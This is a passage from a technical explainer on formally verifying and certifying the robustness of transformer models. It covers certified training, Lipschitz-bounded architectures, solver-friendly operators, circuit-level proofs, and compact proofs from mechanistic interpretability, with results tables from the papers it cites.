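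| Changes | Model | Chebyshev: before | Chebyshev: after | Hoeffding: before | Hoeffding: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Llama | 7.9% | 17.4% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Format | Olmo | 8.9% | 36.4% | 3.9% | 17.0% |
| Format | Qwen | 9.4% | 55.7% | 0% | 27.4% |
| Text | Llama | 20.7% | 29.5% | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| Text | Olmo | 8.8% | 13.5% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| Text | Qwen | 32.4% | 63.8% | 12.4% | 31.0% |

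The correction raised the certified share in every case but one. Zhou and colleagues also derived guarantees for new questions from the same source. For Qwen with format changes, the average guaranteed accuracy on randomly changed prompts rose from 2.0% to 37.9%. These figures are low partly because each task had only 30 held-out questions, which lowers the certified share by about 25 percentage points before the guarantee is computed.

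The certificates for individual examples aren't fully proven, because Zhou and colleagues estimated the range of the shifts from half of the sampled changes, and an unseen change could fall outside it. In their tests on the other half, certified examples had nearly 100% accuracy, so the estimates seem reasonable. But counting correct answers directly would give a similar guarantee without assuming that the estimated range covers unseen changes. If a model answers correctly on 29 independent random changes to a prompt, we can be 95% confident that it does so on at least 90% of all such changes, since 0.9^29 is about 0.047. The analysis of shifts is more useful for explaining why harmless changes cause errors and how to reduce them than for certifying examples.

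Zhou and colleagues report preliminary results for generated answers, without certificates. Text changes lowered Qwen's exact-match score on GSM8K by 34.3 points. Correcting the main direction of the shift in layer 8 recovered 69% of the lost points, but the same correction in layer 32 lowered the score further.

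## Can a transformer be built or trained to be easier to verify?

A developer who can train a model can change its training or architecture to make the bounds tight, instead of relying on loose bounds or sampling.

### Adding the bound to the training loss

Certified training produced the verifiable image networks and the 2019 text models described earlier. It minimises an upper bound on the worst loss that any permitted input can cause. Suppose a verifier has computed a lower bound m_j on the margin between the correct label and each other label j. The cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for classifiers, is then at most

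log(1 + Σ e^(−m_j))

for every input in the perturbation set. If there are two labels and the margin on the original input is 3, the ordinary loss is only 0.05. If the verifier's lower bound on the margin is −1, the certified loss is 1.31, so training keeps changing the weights to raise the bound. The bound can rise because the network becomes more stable or because it becomes easier to analyse.

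Training with tighter bounds doesn't always produce better networks. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2022) notes that interval bounds can outperform more complicated relaxations in training, although they are much looser on ordinary networks.

Xu, Shi and colleagues brought certified training to transformers in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020). Their software derives linear bounds for any architecture automatically, much as standard tools derive gradients. They trained a sentiment classifier on SST-2 and allowed up to six words in a sentence to change to listed synonyms. To save time, they bounded the inner layers with intervals and used backward substitution only from the final output. The resulting bound has one term per word, so the verifier can find the worst replacements without checking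 every combination. For example, if replacing three words would lower the bound by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only two may change, the bound falls by 0.8.

| Training | Correct on unchanged text | Certified, one synonym | Certified, six synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82.0% | 65.0% | 38.7% |
| With interval bounds | 78.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| With intervals and linear bounds | 78.5% | 77.4% | 77.4% |

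Certified training doubled the share of sentences certified against six synonym substitutions but lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.5 points. Nearly every sentence the trained model classified correctly was also certified. The results for one and six substitutions are almost identical, probably because the interval boxes allow every word to change at once. If so, many of these certificates cover more than six substitutions.

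A classifier with two labels is an easy case. Earlier methods bounded the margin against each rival label separately, so the computation needed for training grew with the number of labels. Xu and colleagues removed this factor by bounding the loss directly, and training their image networks took about three to five times as long as normal training. They tried at most 1,000 labels, on small versions of ImageNet photographs, while GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50 times as many tokens. The 1,000-label network classified 16.2% of images correctly, and 8.7% were proven to stay correctly classified under any pixel changes of up to 1/255.

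### Limiting how much each layer amplifies a change

Certified training prepares a network for one kind of perturbation set. A developer can instead limit the Lipschitz constant of every layer, so that certifying an input takes only one run of the model. If the logits have a Lipschitz constant of L in Euclidean distance, *Lipschitz Thinking* gives the certified radius as

margin/(√2·L).

Standard attention has no finite constant, so limiting the weights isn't enough. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, also changed the architecture:

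- They replaced each residual sum x + f(x) with a weighted average, (1 − α)x + αf(x), where α is 1 divided by the number of residual blocks. If f has a constant of 1, so does the average, whereas the constant of the ordinary sum could be 2.
- They divided attention scores by d instead of √d and scaled the output of attention by a third. This limits the constant of attention to 1 if the vectors it reads have a root mean square of at most 1.
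- They removed layer normalisation and rescaled the activation function.

After every training step, they also adjusted each weight matrix to keep its largest singular value, suitably rescaled, below a chosen limit. One method divides the whole matrix by its largest singular value. Another shrinks the singular values that are too large and leaves the small ones almost unchanged. Both worked best with Muon, an optimiser whose updates have a known maximum size.

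The table shows results for models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. Accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly.

| Limit on each weight matrix | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| none (normal training) | none | 39.4% |
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% |

Matching the normal model's accuracy also took four times as many training tokens. At that accuracy, the Lipschitz bound is too high to give a useful certificate.

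The weighted average stops the bound from growing only if each block's constant is at most 1. With a limit of 16 per matrix, a feed-forward block can have a constant of 256 because it contains two matrices. In a model with 12 layers and 24 residual blocks, averaging reduces this to a factor of about 11.6 per block, but the 12 feed-forward blocks together still multiply the bound by about 6 × 10^12. The attention blocks increase it much further, because their constants grow with the size of their inputs.

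The model with the 10^264 bound probably amplifies changes far less than the bound allows. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the normal model. Newhouse and colleagues therefore suggest that their bounds may be loose.

Even the bound of 10 allows large changes in individual logits, because it limits only the root mean square of the changes across all the logits. If the embeddings change by 0.1 on this measure, the logits change by at most 1. But with 50,257 tokens, almost all of that change could fall on two logits and move the gap between them by as much as 317, compared with at most 2 if there were only two labels. The same Lipschitz bound is therefore far more useful for a classifier with few labels than for a language model with a large vocabulary.

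A smaller, three-layer transformer did better on the easier task of modeling Shakespeare's text, reaching 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. It had a lower loss than a larger published model without such a bound, but Newhouse and colleagues caution that the published model may not have been carefully tuned.

### Replacing attention in image models

Image classifiers give some indication of how much harder attention itself makes verification. In *LipShiFT*, Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025) compared networks on CIFAR-10 for pixel changes with a total Euclidean length of up to 36/255. CertViT uses the distance-based attention that Kim and colleagues proposed, which has a finite Lipschitz constant. LipShiFT replaces attention with a fixed pattern of moving some entries of each vector between positions.

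| Network | Parameters | Correct | Correct with a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertViT | 41 million | 75.1% | 33.1% |
| LipShiFT | 49 million | 73.6% | 65.2% |
| Best residual convolutional network | 49 million | 87.0% | 78.1% |

Removing attention nearly doubled certified accuracy and hardly changed ordinary accuracy. The networks were also trained differently, so attention may not explain the whole gap, but extra training images account for only about two points of LipShiFT's certified accuracy. Removing attention may not suit language, because a fixed pattern can't vary which words are used according to their meaning.

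### Operators that a solver can handle

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* keeps attention but replaces the functions that are difficult for exact solvers. It replaces softmax with sparsemax, the piecewise linear function that Liao et al. also used, which can give a token a weight of exactly zero. It also replaces the smooth activation function with LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to zero.

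In a model the size of GPT-2 small, these two changes raised the validation loss from 3.134 to 3.197. Normalisation was harder to replace. A piecewise linear substitute called BandNorm raised the loss to 3.318 by itself. Training with ordinary layer normalisation and removing it afterwards worked better. Over 5,000 further training steps, the divisions by each vector's own standard deviation were replaced, one layer at a time, with divisions by fixed numbers, which can be merged into the next weight matrix. The final loss was 3.206, which is 0.009 higher than before the removal.

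This is evidence that a language model can do without the division that loosens bounds so badly, and it is much stronger than the evidence from Shi and colleagues' small classifiers. The model's perplexity, a standard measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was about 7% higher than the original architecture's. The paper doesn't test the model on a broad set of other tasks.

However, the products inside attention remain. With vectors of 768 entries, they produce nonlinear formulas too large for the solver, so direct verification is still intractable.

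### Verifying one circuit

The paper therefore verifies circuits, which are small parts of a model that carry out one task when the contributions of all the other parts are set to zero. In a model with about 8,000 parameters, it verifies one circuit that chooses a closing quotation mark and another that chooses a closing bracket. Each task has 128 possible inputs. The solver proved that each circuit always agrees with a simple reference program. It also proved a form of output consistency: each circuit's decision doesn't change when irrelevant parts of the input do.

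At GPT-2 scale, searches for small circuits found ones that were almost right. A quotation circuit with 17 connections answered 511 of 512 new prompts correctly. The bracket circuit was exact only when it included all 144 attention heads, so it was no simpler than the model's full attention.

The paper then built a verifiable circuit by replacing an attention head's learned pattern with an explicit rule based on token identities and positions, and retraining only the matrices that read from and write to that head. For any prompt, the rule fixes which tokens the head reads, so no products of varying queries and keys remain. The final circuit has three connections, and the verifier proved its properties for 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds.

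These proofs cover only the circuit's choice between a single and a double quotation mark, not the whole vocabulary or the rest of the model. When the researcher disabled the two heads originally chosen for replacement, the full model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, so it has another way to do the task that the proofs don't cover. Running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would also have established which mark it chooses for each.

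The verifier proves that the choice stays the same under any change of up to 0.01 in each entry of the final residual vector, which enumeration can't prove. But this vector comes after all the attention in the circuit, so the result doesn't show which changes of wording would keep the vector within that limit.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out from a network's weights how it computes its answers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) used such explanations to shorten proofs of a model's performance. It studied 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no feed-forward block, trained to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The models learned to attend about 3.4 times as much to each number as to the number one below it, and to copy the number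 they attend to most.

The table compares three ways to prove a lower bound on accuracy over all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 1.4 × 10^14 | 99.9% |
| Use the model's structure | 3.4 × 10^7 | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2.1 × 10^6 | 70.2% |

The 95.3% proof takes about four million times less computation than running the model on every input. It relies on the fact that if these models answer correctly on certain sequences with at most three distinct numbers, they also answer correctly on sequences that mix those numbers. Because the proof assumes the worst order for the numbers before the last one, certifying an input also certifies every reordering of its first three numbers, which is a small example of proven consistency.

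The shortest proofs lose accuracy for reasons that also affect other verifiers. The 70.2% proof proves only 34.9% if it bounds two terms separately without correcting for their dependence on the same number. Gross and colleagues also tried replacing each of several matrices with a simple approximation and bounding the errors one by one. The combined error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which made the proof useless. They expect this to be a serious obstacle in larger models, because there may be no short explanation of why small errors don't accumulate.

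Later work has extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) found that a better explanation of networks trained on a type of abstract algebra gave shorter proofs and tighter bounds. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains and proves bounds for a feed-forward ReLU block, which earlier explanations of addition models had left out. The right answer in these tasks follows from a short mathematical rule, but there is no comparable rule for rewording a question in ordinary language. It is therefore unclear how much of the method would carry over.

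### Is a guarantee for a different model useful?

None of these guarantees applies to the language models people use now, and the redesigned models are much less capable. The certified SST-2 transformer classified 78.5% of unchanged sentences correctly, while Wang and colleagues reported 91.0% for Vicuna with their smoothing method. These extra errors could matter more to ordinary users than the proof does.

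A small verified model can still be enough when consistency matters for one decision. For example, a company could use a certified classifier to decide whether a customer's message asks for a refund, and a language model to write the reply. If the language model receives only the classifier's label and uses greedy decoding, a certificate for the label also covers the whole reply. The language model then has only two possible inputs, so the company can read and check both replies.

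This works because the language model never sees the customer's wording. If the model also received the original message, it could contradict the label or answer differently after a typo. But without the message, the model can't use details such as an order number in its reply unless another reliable component extracts them. The approach therefore suits filters, routing and fixed-choice questions better than open-ended conversation.

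The company might also use the classifier only for messages with a certificate and send the rest to a language model. This can break consistency even if every certificate is valid, because the original message might have a certificate while a reworded version does not, and the two would then go to different models. A limit on the classifier's Lipschitz constant can prevent this, because moving an input by some distance can reduce its certified radius by at most that distance. If the original message has a certified radius of 2r, every version within r still has a radius of at least r. A system that requires a radius of r will therefore send all of these versions to the classifier, which will give them the same label.
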